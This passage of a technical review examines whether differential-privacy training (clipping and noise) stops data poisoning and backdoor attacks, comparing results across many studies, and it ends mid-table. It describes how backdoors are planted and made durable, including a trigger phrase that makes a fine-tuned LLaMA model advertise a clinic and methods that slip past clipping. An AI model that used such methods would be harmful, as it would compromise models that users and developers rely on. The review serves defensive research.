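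More poisons can also overcome the noise. DP-SGD adds noise only once, to the sum of the gradients, so ten aligned poisons can shift that sum up to ten times as far as one while the noise stays the same. Hong and colleagues describe the noise as if DP-SGD added it to each gradient separately. Even then, the noise on ten poisons would grow only by a factor of about three, the square root of ten, so the attacker would still gain. They expected that averaging out the noise would take many more poisons than getting around clipping, and their results match that expectation.

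The simplified model makes these attacks look easier than they were. With 10,000 records, batches of 100 and 50 passes, retraining takes about 5,000 steps. One poison appears once per pass and can push the model by up to $50C$, while noise at a multiplier of 0.4 adds up to about $28C$ in any one direction. By this calculation, a single poison could outweigh the noise, yet the successful attacks needed 27.5 poisons. Real poisons probably push less because their gradients shrink and change direction as the model learns, and because clean examples push the model the other way.

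Much weaker noise helped in one other test. Hong and colleagues retrained an ordinary linear classifier with DP-SGD, using a clipping bound of 4.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.01. The attack's success rate with several poisons fell from 100% to 61.64%. When they instead trained the original model privately and retrained it in the ordinary way, the attack always succeeded but needed an average of 3.47 poisons instead of 1.79.

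### Repeated records in language models

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) separates the effects of clipping and noise more cleanly. It studies private information rather than poisoning, but a record that appears many times in the training data resembles a group of identical poisons. The researchers inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between one and 50 times, into the data used to fine-tune four small models. They then gave the models the text that had preceded each address or number and checked whether the models completed it correctly. They compared ordinary training, clipping alone, and clipping with noise at $\varepsilon = 5$.

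Clipping often delayed the leak without preventing it. When an item appeared ten times, LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced it in 64.4% of cases after ordinary training and almost never after training with clipping. At 20 appearances, the rate was 94.7% after ordinary training and 38.7% with clipping, and at 50 appearances the model trained with clipping reproduced every item. For Gemma-3-1B, clipping raised the rate at 50 appearances from 61.7% to 83.3%.

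None of the models trained with noise reproduced any item, even one that appeared 50 times. Group privacy could not have guaranteed this, because 50 copies at $\varepsilon = 5$ give a factor of $e^{250}$. But the noise also made the models less accurate. The table shows this for a test of judging how two sentences relate, where guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time.

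| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

Clipping alone barely reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, while noise lowered VaultGemma's accuracy to chance. Noise may be less effective against a backdoor than against this kind of leak, because a model has to reproduce a whole email address to leak it, while a backdoored classifier only has to choose one wrong label.

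### Attacks that clipping barely touches

An attacker who expects clipping can look for poisoned examples that change the model even when their gradients are short. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, designed such an attack to test how much privacy DP-SGD provides in practice. They reasoned that if poisoned and clean models are easy to tell apart, the training cannot be very private. Clipping alone made many existing attacks much weaker. Using an ordinary backdoor on the clothing pictures, with clipping but no noise, they could show only that epsilon was at least 0.11, even though training without noise has no finite epsilon.

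Their own attack looks for the direction in which trained models vary least and adds copies of one example that pushes the model that way. Models trained on clean data hardly differ in this direction, so even a small shift stands out. The attack therefore needs shorter gradients, and clipping weakens it less. It also worked much better than earlier attacks against full DP-SGD.

Clipping helps even less when the attacker poisons the whole training set. In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) wanted to let companies publish images without competitors being able to train good models on them. They altered every image in CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. They chose the changes so that training on the altered images would produce gradients that make the model worse on clean images.

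A network trained on the altered images classified 44.82% of clean images correctly, compared with about 93% for one trained on the originals. DP-SGD did not help, as accuracy with it was 44.18%. Clipping can reduce the influence of unusually long gradients, but here there were no clean gradients to take their place. The test shows little about noise, because Fowl and colleagues used a noise multiplier of only 0.01, while Hong and colleagues had needed 0.4 and 1.0 to stop attacks with several poisons.

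## Why one noise level does not fit a whole training run

Wei and colleagues argue against constant noise because gradients change in length as a model learns. In their account, honest gradients shrink during training while poisoned ones stay long. Noise that suits the first rounds would then be too strong for honest learning in the last rounds, but no more effective against the poison.

Honest gradients shrink as the model's errors do. With the usual loss function for classifiers, the gradient with respect to the model's class scores is $p - y$, where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose a model that separates automobiles from trucks is 60% sure that a photograph shows an automobile. If the label is correct, this gradient is $(-0.4, 0.4)$, with a length of 0.57. Once the model is 99% sure, the length is only 0.014. If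 an attacker has relabelled the photograph as a truck, the length rises from 0.85 to 1.40, because the model's prediction has moved further from the false label.

Wei and colleagues measured the length of updates on the clothing pictures, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The honest updates became shorter as training went on. The poisoned updates were longer throughout, and their length stayed about the same.

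This pattern depends on the model not learning the poison. Hong and colleagues found that a backdoor's gradients shrank as the model learned the trigger. Flipped labels contradict the honest clients' data, so training on that data keeps undoing what the model learns from them, and the errors stay large. No honest image contains the trigger, so the model can learn it alongside the ordinary task. The argument is probably stronger for label flipping than for backdoors.

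### A worked example

Suppose the clipping bound is $C = 4$ and the noise multiplier is 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of 4 in any one direction. Honest gradients shrink from a length of 4 to 0.5, while poisoned ones stay at 4.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest gradient | 4 | 0.5 |
| Poisoned gradient | 4 | 4 |
| Noise in one direction | 4 | 4 |
| Noise ÷ honest gradient | 1 | 8 |
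| Noise ÷ poisoned gradient | 1 | 1 |

By the end of training, the noise is eight times stronger relative to an honest gradient than at the start, but no stronger relative to a poisoned one. More training can average out the noise. But because accumulated noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps, offsetting an eightfold worse ratio takes 64 times as many steps, and the poison also accumulates over those steps.

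The attackers' share of the total also grows during training. With 90 honest gradients and ten poisoned ones, the honest gradients can contribute at most 360 at the start, and the poisoned ones 40. By the end, the honest gradients can contribute at most 45, so the 40 from the poisoned ones is nearly half of the total.

The fixed clipping bound is part of the problem, since a bound of 4 shortens no gradients at the end of training. With a bound of 0.5 from the start, the poison and the noise would both be eight times smaller, and a higher learning rate could make up for the shorter early steps. But tight clipping can distort the direction of the summed gradient, because it gives an example the model gets badly wrong no more weight than one it gets slightly wrong.

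*Adversarial Resilient and Privacy Preserving Deep Learning* (Wei, 2022) measured both effects in centralised training with a noise multiplier of 6. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a set of face photographs.

| Clipping bound | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.6% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 59.5% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 60.8% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 64.7% |
| 16 | 53.8% | 59.5% |
| 32 | 39.7% | 40.6% |
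| No clipping or noise | 68.7% | 76.6% |

Looser clipping removes less of the honest gradients, so the losses at high clipping bounds must come from the noise, which grows with the bound. This extra noise did not improve privacy. For CIFAR-10, epsilon was about 0.82 at every bound.

Wei and colleagues describe the same problem as a gap between the clipping bound $C$ and the sensitivity $S$, their term for the length of the longest clipped gradient in a batch. They write this as $S \gg C$, but the inequality should be $C \gg S$, because the noise is excessive when the bound is much larger than the gradients. Clipping also prevents $S$ from exceeding $C$.

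### Noise and the gap between honest and poisoned updates

Wei and colleagues also tested how much noise it takes to hide the difference between honest and poisoned updates. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, 10% of the clients relabelled automobiles as trucks. The researchers plotted the updates using principal component analysis, which reduces long vectors to the few directions in which they vary most. The honest and poisoned updates formed separate groups.

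Small fixed noise, with $C = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, left the groups apart, while larger noise, with $C = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 2$, pulled them together. The standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.01 to 1, a hundredfold increase, or twentyfold relative to the clipping bound.

Wei and colleagues conclude that large noise can cancel the poison if attackers are a small minority. They rely on a result from mechanism design, the study of rules that give people a reason to be honest. Under $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, one participant can gain at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$ by lying, on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit is about 0.11 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ it is about 1.7, which is above the scale's maximum and so rules nothing out. The limit also applies to only one participant, and several attackers can gain more.

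Wei and colleagues warn that poisoned updates may dominate some rounds if more than half of the clients are malicious. In the worked example, attackers need to make up only one ninth of the clients to match the honest clients' total push at the end of training, because each poisoned gradient is then eight times as long as an honest one.

The plots are weak evidence that the noise protects the shared model. The noise spreads out both groups but does not move their centres, so the poisoned updates still shift the server's average. The plots also do not show how many automobiles the model misclassified at either noise level.

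### Early and late poisoning

Another argument against constant noise is that poisoning can do more damage late in training than early. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Wei and colleagues compared attackers who poisoned only the first 120 of 200 rounds with attackers who poisoned only the last 60. The victim class was again automobiles. Later clean training corrected the early poison, and the late attack did more harm to the victim class in the finished model, although it lasted half as long.

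They attribute the recovery to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose one task when it trains on another. If the attackers flipped labels, the model's errors on correctly labelled pictures of automobiles produce large gradients once the attackers leave. These gradients push the model directly back towards the right answer, and they shrink again as the errors disappear.

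The attackers controlled only 10% of the clients but made them available more often than honest ones, so each update the server received had a 60% to 90% chance of being malicious. Most updates in the poisoned rounds therefore came from attackers, whereas the noise defence requires malicious updates to be a small minority.

The comparison also favours the late attack, because 80 clean rounds followed the early attack and none followed the late one. It shows that poison near the end of training is more likely to survive into the finished model, but not that a single poisoned update does more damage late in training than early on.

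Tolpegin and colleagues, whose work Wei and colleagues cite for the timing claim, found that much of the advantage of poisoning late comes from recency. They ran 200 rounds with five clients in each, and let attackers take part only before or only after round 75. After early poisoning, the model usually recovered quickly and always ended about as accurate as an unpoisoned one, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed an extra 50 to 100 rounds. Late poisoning could leave the model worse at the end, but its effect also faded quickly whenever the server picked fewer malicious clients.

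The model recognised a smaller share of victim-class images when the last training round included at least one malicious client than when it included none. The share was on average 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on the clothing pictures. For coats relabelled as shirts, it fell from 89.6% to 51.5%.

Recovery can be slower. In another test by Wei and colleagues, poison from later rounds stayed effective for 30 to 50 rounds.

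More recent studies broadly agree that late label flipping does more harm. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) compared attacks on eight kinds of model. Flipping labels only in the middle of training had little effect, while flipping them at the end or throughout did more damage.

An attacker can also start too late. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) tested attacks on CIFAR-10 that began at different points from round 1 to round 450 and continued from then on. Attacks that began between rounds 100 and 200, when the model was close to its final accuracy, worked best. Later starts worked less well, probably because they left too few rounds for the model to learn the backdoor.

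### How long backdoors last

Honest data contradicts flipped labels but rarely includes a backdoor's trigger, so backdoors can outlast label flipping. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) measures a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack stops during which its success rate stays above 50%. The paper explains forgetting with a model in which the attacker has changed a single weight. The backdoor remains if honest training leaves that weight alone, but any later update to the weight may overwrite the change.

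In one attack, the attacker finds the weights that changed most in the previous round's update and avoids changing them. In a test on predicting the next word in Reddit posts, this extended the backdoor's lifespan from 17 rounds to 70.

Weak fixed noise, too small to reduce accuracy on ordinary text, cut these lifespans to 13 rounds for the ordinary backdoor and 41 for the durable one. Noise can therefore speed up forgetting even when it does not prevent the attack. The noise had more effect on the durable backdoor, probably because honest updates had hardly disturbed the weights that backdoor used. The durable backdoor with noise still lasted more than twice as long as the ordinary one without it.

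Dao and colleagues began their repeated attacks only after the model had converged, then ran 300 clean rounds. They found much larger differences between attacks in those clean rounds. The table shows how many rounds each backdoor lasted, with and without clipping; 299 means the backdoor lasted until the end of the test.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, clipping | Handwriting, no defence | Handwriting, clipping |
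|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 263 | 127 | 48 | 51 |
| Unusual images | 0 | 0 | 198 | 184 |
| Optimised trigger (A3FL) | 299 | 299 | 40 | 78 |
| Optimised trigger (IBA) | 299 | 299 | 299 | 299 |

That attack's average success rate was already below 50% when poisoning stopped, so the zeros do not mean that honest training erased a strong backdoor. Clipping halved the lifespan of the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 but did not shorten it on handwriting data.

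How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the server's learning rate, which sets how far each round's average moves the shared model. With a high rate, the model learned the fixed trigger faster but also forgot it faster. A rate of 0.1 made the backdoor slower to plant and harder to remove. Dao and colleagues used 0.1 for the defences that have such a setting, which may explain some of the long lifespans.

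Two later papers show that early poison can survive. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part in the first 400 rounds and then left. The server used FLAME, a defence that filters out unusual updates, clips the rest and adds noise. Older backdoors, including the one from Zhang and colleagues, gradually faded, but a new attack that optimises its trigger and keeps the backdoor separate from the main task still had a high success rate after the attackers left.

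*STAIN-FL* (2026) found that a stronger backdoor does not necessarily last longer. Continuous poisoning reached an average peak success rate of 77.1%, compared with 56.7% for occasional poisoning. In one setting, however, the backdoor's success rate took 250 rounds to settle below 25% after occasional poisoning, but only 53 rounds after continuous poisoning.

The timing claim therefore holds better for label flipping than for backdoors. A defender who expects only flipped labels can rely on later clean rounds to repair much of the early damage, but a durable backdoor planted early may remain at the end of training.

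### Conflicting needs late in training

Honest learning can tolerate the least noise late in training, which is also when label flipping is most likely to affect the finished model. Suppose the developer in the worked example keeps the clipping bound at 4 and changes only the noise. Lowering the noise from 4 to 0.5 would bring it back to the size of the honest gradient, but a poisoned gradient would then be eight times the size of the noise. At a compromise of 1.4, the noise would still be 2.8 times the size of the honest gradient, and the poisoned gradient would be 2.8 times the size of the noise.

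Protecting privacy requires a different noise schedule. An attacker who steals a client's gradients can sometimes use them to reconstruct the training images. Wei and colleagues found that this works best early in training, when the gradients carry the most information. They propose noise that starts large and shrinks with the gradients, which would suit both privacy and accuracy, but acknowledge that it may be too weak in later rounds to counteract the poison.

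## Backdoor success and clean accuracy under fixed noise

The clean accuracy that a developer loses by weakening a backdoor with fixed noise varies widely between studies. Nearly eliminating a backdoor lowered clean accuracy by less than three percentage points in one centralised experiment and by about 14 in a federated one. These are averages, and accuracy falls much more on some kinds of clean input than on others.

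### Weak noise against one attacker

Early results suggested that a little noise might be enough to stop a backdoor. Sun and colleagues trained a model to recognize digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. One of the 30 (3.3%) was malicious and scaled up its updates to make the model read 7s by 30 particular writers, about 300 images, as 1s.

In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2, so the server could clip updates at 3 without affecting most honest clients. After averaging, an attacker's clipped update can move the model by at most 0.1 per round. Clipping at 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. Clipping at 5 did not stop it, but adding weak noise reduced the backdoor's success, again with little loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues gave no rule for choosing the clipping bound or the amount of noise.

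Naseri and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,400 clients, 24 of which took part in each round, including one malicious client. The attacker turned one corner pixel white and labelled every altered image 0. The table shows the results after 300 rounds. Without an attack, the model classified 94% of digits correctly.

| Defence | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
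| Clipping at 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 5, weak noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Server-side noise, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 38% | 83% |
| Server-side noise, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 6% | 78% |
| Client-side noise, $\varepsilon = 7.5$ | 47% | 82% |
| Client-side noise, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 10% | 62% or 69% |

Naseri and colleagues give both figures for the last accuracy. They conclude that privacy noise protects better than clipping or weak noise, but on digits that conclusion depends on the looser clipping bound of 5. Clipping at 3 stopped the backdoor about as well as server-side noise at $\varepsilon = 3$ and left accuracy 12 points higher.

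The milder privacy settings did worse than clipping on both measures. At $\varepsilon = 8$, server-side noise left the backdoor about as strong as clipping at 5 did, and accuracy was seven points lower. A looser clipping bound in the private runs could explain this. Client-side noise has another weakness, because DP-SGD clips each example's gradient but does not limit the client's whole update.

### Other tasks

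Naseri and colleagues also tested photographs, Reddit posts and tweets, again with one attacker in every round. The attacker was about 10% of the participants in a round for photographs and Reddit posts, and about 1% for tweets. In the photographs, it labelled red cars as cats. On Reddit, it taught the model to finish three sentences about London with chosen words, such as "living in London is cheap". For tweets, it taught the model to answer "negative" when it saw the phrase "I feel great".

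Each cell gives backdoor success first and clean accuracy second. The Reddit success rates are averages over the three sentences.

| Data | No defence | Clipping | Server-side noise | Client-side noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90% / 84% | 26% / no loss | 8% / 78% ($\varepsilon = 2.8$) | 10% / 67% ($\varepsilon = 2.5$) |
| Reddit posts | 81% / 20% | 64% / 20% | 43% / 16% ($\varepsilon = 1.2$) | 48% / 15% ($\varepsilon = 1.7$) |
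| Tweets | 95% / 80% | 43% / 80% | 15% / 55% ($\varepsilon = 2.2$) | 20% / 58% ($\varepsilon = 1.9$) |

The strongest evidence for privacy noise comes from the photographs, where server-side noise cut the backdoor's success well below the level reached with clipping but lowered clean accuracy by six points.

The result is worst on the tweets, where the noise destroyed most of the model's usefulness along with the backdoor. The model had learned very little, since its accuracy was 55% and guessing between "positive" and "negative" would be right about half the time. Its backdoor rate was low because it called 85% of the triggered tweets positive. It may have picked up on the cheerful trigger phrase, or it may have favoured that answer in general.

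On Reddit, accuracy at predicting the next word, a hard task, fell from 20% to 16%. Naseri and colleagues describe this loss as very small, but it is a fifth of the model's correct predictions, a larger share than the digit reader lost in going from 92% to 78%. The backdoor still worked 43% of the time.

### More attackers and longer training

In a second set of tests, Naseri and colleagues used 100 clients each for digits and photographs, and varied how many were malicious. All clients took part in every round. Each arrow points from the value with no defence to the value with the named defence.

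| Data | Malicious clients | Defence | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10% | Server-side noise, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 67% → 20% | 98% → 82% |
| Digits | 30% | Client-side noise | 97% → 35% | 96% → 70% |
| Digits | 50% | Clipping at 5, weak noise | 98% → 42% | 96% → 84% |
| Photographs | 10% | Server-side noise, $\varepsilon = 2.8$ | 58% → 30% | 93% → 79% |
| Photographs | 10% | Client-side noise | 58% → 36% | 93% → 78% |
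| Photographs | 50% | Clipping at 10, weak noise | 85% → 60% | 86% → 75% |

With server-side noise at $\varepsilon = 3$, the digit backdoor succeeded 6% of the time when one of 24 clients was malicious. It succeeded 20% of the time when ten of 100 were, even though the undefended attack was weaker in this test. When half the clients were malicious, weak noise added little protection beyond clipping. On digits, clipping alone gave 47% backdoor success and 91% clean accuracy, and adding the noise lowered backdoor success by five points and clean accuracy by seven.

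The results for client-side noise depend on the attackers adding it too. Attackers who skip the noise strengthen the backdoor. When 30 malicious clients did this, the honest clients' noise still reduced accuracy from about 96% to 76% on digits and from about 90% to 73% on photographs.

Tests of 300 rounds may also overstate how well a defence works. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) compared clipping, noise and several methods that filter out suspicious updates, using a digit reader trained for 12,000 rounds with 3% of the clients malicious. Under every defence, the backdoor's success rate eventually approached 100%. The paper calls this backdoor leakage. A defence removes most of the poison in each round, but the rest accumulates.

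In the simplified model of a repeated push, going from 300 training rounds to 12,000 makes the ratio of poison to noise about six times larger if the developer doesn't change the noise level. Keeping the total epsilon constant over a longer run requires more noise in every round, which limits the ratio but reduces accuracy.

Stopping training early can avoid some of this loss in clean accuracy. With 3% malicious clients, the model reached 99% clean accuracy before the backdoor worked more than 1% of the time. With 25%, the model learned the backdoor before the ordinary task, so no stopping point was safe.

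### Backdoors in rare inputs

Sun and colleagues allowed honest clients to hold correctly labelled examples of the digits under attack, so honest training could push back. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, designed attacks that avoid this resistance. Their edge-case backdoors use inputs that a good model would normally classify correctly but that hardly ever appear in the training or test data. Formally, if $P_X$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs, every input $x$ in the attacker's set satisfies

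$$P_X(x) \le p$$

for some small $p$ above zero. They exclude $p = 0$ because a defender can more easily detect inputs that never occur at all.

Attackers labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. They also trained a sentiment classifier to label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Few honest clients have such examples, so little in their data contradicts the false labels. Clean accuracy does not reveal the attack either, because the test set does not contain these inputs.

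The experiments tested three ways of planting the backdoor. In the simplest, the attacker trains normally on a mixture of clean and mislabelled examples. In the second, the attacker also pulls its model back towards the shared model whenever the two are more than a chosen distance apart. If that distance is no greater than the server's clipping bound, clipping leaves the update unchanged. In the third, the attacker also scales up the update, but keeps it within the same distance.

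The attacks needed only 0.5% to 1% of clients to be malicious, and neither clipping nor the noise defences stopped them. Even attackers who only changed their data could succeed, although earlier studies had found that averaging with honest updates defeated such attacks. Dao and colleagues later ran tests with unusual images and found that clipping made no difference to the attack's success.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, if an attacker can fool a model by slightly altering an input, a change to the model's weights can plant a backdoor. The weight change needed is at most a constant times the size of the input change. A small weight change is hard to stop by clipping, because it fits within the clipping bound or can be spread over a few rounds.

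Noise can weaken a backdoor even when honest participants have no counterexamples. In Naseri and colleagues' test with photographs, only the attacker had the images of red cars, yet server-side noise cut the backdoor's success to 8%. But that attacker relied on scaled updates, which clipping shortens. Clipping does not affect an attacker who stays within the clipping bound from the start, so any protection has to come from the noise.

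### The cost in larger models

Noise can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) divided CIFAR-10 among 10,000 simulated devices, each with five photographs from a single class. One hundred devices took part in each of 2,400 rounds. With no attackers, clipping at 5 did not reduce test accuracy. Adding noise with a variance of 0.001 reduced it by at least 12%, although this noise was far too small to guarantee any privacy. In a separate comparison, also without attackers, accuracy was 90.0% with no defence, 88.0% with clipping and 70.5% with noise.

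Panda and colleagues took their noise level from Sun and colleagues, who had found that it did little harm. They apparently read the figure of 0.025 as a standard deviation, since its square is 0.000625, which rounds to 0.001. The task was harder than recognizing digits, and the model had about seven million weights.

A rough calculation shows why the large number of weights matters. Noise with a variance of 0.001 has a standard deviation of about 0.032 in each weight and a total length of about 84 across all of them. If each of 100 devices adds its own noise, averaging shrinks that length tenfold to about 8, which is still more than the maximum length of 5 for the average of the clipped updates. In any single direction, however, the averaged noise has a standard deviation of only 0.003, while one attacker among the 100 devices can push the model by 0.05 per round. As in the simplified model,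 the noise is larger than the honest update overall but smaller than the attacker's push in the direction of the poison.

Noise combined with tighter clipping mostly stopped an attack by 1% of the devices, but lowered test accuracy by about 20%. The attacker mislabelled hundreds of photographs and wanted the model to learn every wrong label. The photographs had no trigger in common, so the model had to memorise many unrelated errors. Noise probably disrupts these more easily than a single repeated pattern.

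Panda and colleagues proposed a defence that adds no noise. The server clips the updates, averages them and changes only the weights with the largest accumulated changes. When colluding attackers made up 2% of devices, this defence cut attack success on CIFAR-10 to 4.6%, compared with 100% for clipping alone. Without attackers, the model's accuracy was 79.8% or 87.0%, depending on how many weights the server changed in each round.

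In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a still larger model, the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion weights, on medical questions divided among four clients. Each client clipped its update at $C = 5$ and added noise with a multiplier of 0.0001. This was the largest multiplier that kept training stable; 0.0005 and 0.001 did substantial damage.

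Even at 0.0001, the answers became much worse. With no attack, their average score from another language model fell from 7.69 to 3.69 out of 10. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, it fell from 7.46 to 3.85.

The backdoor made the model recommend a particular clinic when a question ended with "Can you suggest a clinic?". With the noise, the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered questions after full fine-tuning and on 95% with LoRA. But the attacker in this study is the server, and all four clients are honest. The server reconstructs some of the clients' training material from their updates, adds the trigger and the advertisement, and trains the finished model on the result.

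The clients' noise makes this reconstruction less accurate, but the server poisons the model after the last round, so the clients never add noise to the poisoned update. The experiment therefore cannot show whether noise would stop a malicious client. Its accuracy results are more useful because the loss occurred without any poisoning.

The clipping bound probably made that loss worse than necessary. With $C = 5$ and a multiplier of 0.0001, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0005 in each weight. Over eight billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 45, or 22 after averaging over four clients. In a noise-free run on the same medical data, the changes between rounds had an average length of 0.144, measured on the first five and last five layers, so a bound of 5 was very loose. Lowering it to 0.5 would have allowed a multiplier of 0.001, ten times larger, with the same amount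 of noise, though that is still tiny by the standards of private training.

Further training on clean data worked better against this backdoor. When a client trained a poisoned model on more clean questions, five at a time, the backdoor's success rate fell from 95% to 42% after 40 steps and to 8% after 100. The clients had added no noise to this model.

### Fine-tuning with a pretrained network

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) found that noise reduced clean accuracy much less in a centralised study, *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*. They placed a small patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs from one class and relabelled them as another class. With half of the class poisoned, or 5% of all the training data, an undefended model had 91.2% clean accuracy and 98.1% backdoor success.

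They compared DP-SGD with two other approaches. PATE trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and uses their noisy vote to label examples for a "student" model, which the developer releases. Label privacy protects only the labels of the training examples, usually by randomising them, and treats the images as public.

For each method, Razmi and colleagues looked for the largest epsilon that kept backdoor success at or below 1%. In this test, they poisoned 500 images, which is 10% of the class and 1% of the training data. ALIBI and LP-2ST are two versions of label privacy.

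| Method | $\varepsilon$ | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ALIBI | 2 | 89.5% |
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.7% |
| PATE | no noise | 85.0% |
| LP-2ST | 0.9 | 79.9% |

DP-SGD's clean accuracy was only about 2.6 points lower than the undefended model's. Group privacy gives no useful guarantee for 500 poisoned records at $\varepsilon = 2$, so the protection measured in the experiment was far stronger than the theory guarantees.

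Starting from a pretrained network probably explains much of why Razmi and colleagues lost so little clean accuracy. They extracted features with a network already trained on another large set of photographs, and trained only a small classifier of about half a million weights on those features. The noise therefore disturbed fewer weights, and the poison could not change the features. Panda and colleagues trained their whole network with noise and reached 70.5% clean accuracy.

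The protection also depended on the amount of poison. With half of the class poisoned, LP-2ST at $\varepsilon = 1$ reached 78% accuracy, but the backdoor still worked 39% of the time. At nearly the same epsilon and accuracy, LP-2ST had almost eliminated the smaller attack.

PATE worked best without noise. When 200 teachers split 40,000 images, each learns from about 200, only a few of them poisoned, so the teachers often disagree about images with the trigger. The developer can discard any image on which too few teachers agree. Raising this threshold weakened the backdoor with little loss of accuracy, while adding noise to the votes reduced both backdoor success and accuracy. Most of the protection therefore came from splitting the data and discarding doubtful labels, neither of which provides differential privacy by itself.

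Settings other than epsilon also changed the results for DP-SGD. More noise generally lowered both accuracy and backdoor success, but how fast each fell depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With a low learning rate, high noise and tight clipping, the model could learn the trigger better than the ordinary images. Razmi and colleagues suspect that a model can still learn a striking, repeated pattern when it can barely learn anything else. They chose their settings by measuring attack success, which a developer cannot do without knowing the trigger.

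### Why the studies disagree

Epsilon is a poor predictor of backdoor success, as two results on handwritten digits show. With server-side noise at $\varepsilon = 3$, Naseri and colleagues found 6% backdoor success and 78% accuracy. Li and colleagues (2026) used the nominally stronger setting of $\varepsilon = 1$ and found 77% backdoor success and 79% accuracy.

The difficulty arises partly because a server-side epsilon covers a client's whole dataset, which was 100 images in Naseri and colleagues' first digit test, while a client-side epsilon covers a single image. Epsilon also covers single records in centralised training, but the attacker there cannot skip the noise or scale up an update.

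The noise needed to stop a backdoor also depends on the kind of backdoor. A corner patch on hundreds of images is easy to learn because every image repeats the same simple pattern. A backdoor triggered by a rare input needs only a small change to the model, and training on clean data does little to undo it. Hundreds of unrelated wrong labels are harder to learn. A noise level that stops one of these attacks may therefore be too weak for another, and the level needed also varies with the number of attackers and the length of training.

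Studies also differ in how they measure the loss of accuracy. Panda and colleagues compare the noisy model with one trained without noise or attackers, which is the right comparison for a developer whose only aim is to stop poisoning. They point out that a developer who needs differential privacy anyway has already accepted the loss of accuracy, so any protection against backdoors requires no further loss. That developer would accept the digit reader's 78% accuracy to get privacy at $\varepsilon = 3$, and its low backdoor rate is an added benefit. A developer with no need for privacy could have set the clipping threshold to 3 and kept about 90% accuracy.

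## Which clean inputs the noise harms

Noise added during training changes the model's weights, which moves the boundaries between classes. The trained model adds no noise to queries, so it misclassifies a clean input on the wrong side of a moved boundary every time, until the developer trains a new model.

Noise is most likely to cause errors on clean inputs near the decision boundary. Suppose it shifts a classifier's score for each input by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. An input whose score is a distance $m$ on the correct side of the boundary is then misclassified with probability $\Phi(-m/s)$, which is about 0.1% at a distance of $3s$ and about 31% at $0.5s$. If 90% of inputs are at $3s$ and 10% are at $0.5s$, average accuracy is still 96.8%, but accuracy on the inputs nearer the boundary is only 69%.

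### Vulnerability difference and friendly fire

In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (2021), Oprea and Jagielski proposed two measures that look at individual inputs. The vulnerability difference compares a defended model with an undefended one on the attacker's target. Let $L_{\text{clean}}$ be the loss on the target after ordinary training on clean data, $L_{\text{poison}}$ the loss after ordinary training on poisoned data, and $L_{\text{defended}}$ the loss after defended training on the same poisoned data. Then

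$$V = \frac{L_{\text{defended}} - L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{poison}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the defence undid the attack, and 1 means it made no difference. A value above 1 means the target is worse off than with no defence.

Friendly fire is the harm that a defence does outside the attack's target. For an input $x$ and a threshold $T$, it is the probability that the defence raises the loss on $x$ by more than $T$:

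$$\text{FF} = \Pr\left[\ell_{\text{defended}}(x) - \ell_{\text{ordinary}}(x) > T\right].$$

Both models train on the same data, which may be clean or poisoned.

Oprea and Jagielski applied these measures to logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained with objective perturbation. This method does not clip gradients and becomes ordinary training as epsilon grows, so it isolates the effect of privacy. They used Ma and colleagues' artificial two-dimensional data and the handwritten 3s and 5s from MNIST, a set of digit images. For each target, they replaced five training records with five copies of the target carrying the wrong label. They describe 100 targets in the main text and 20 in an appendix. The table gives medians over the targets, with friendly fire measured on clean data at $T = 0.1$.

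| Data | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy of private model | Vulnerability difference | Friendly fire |
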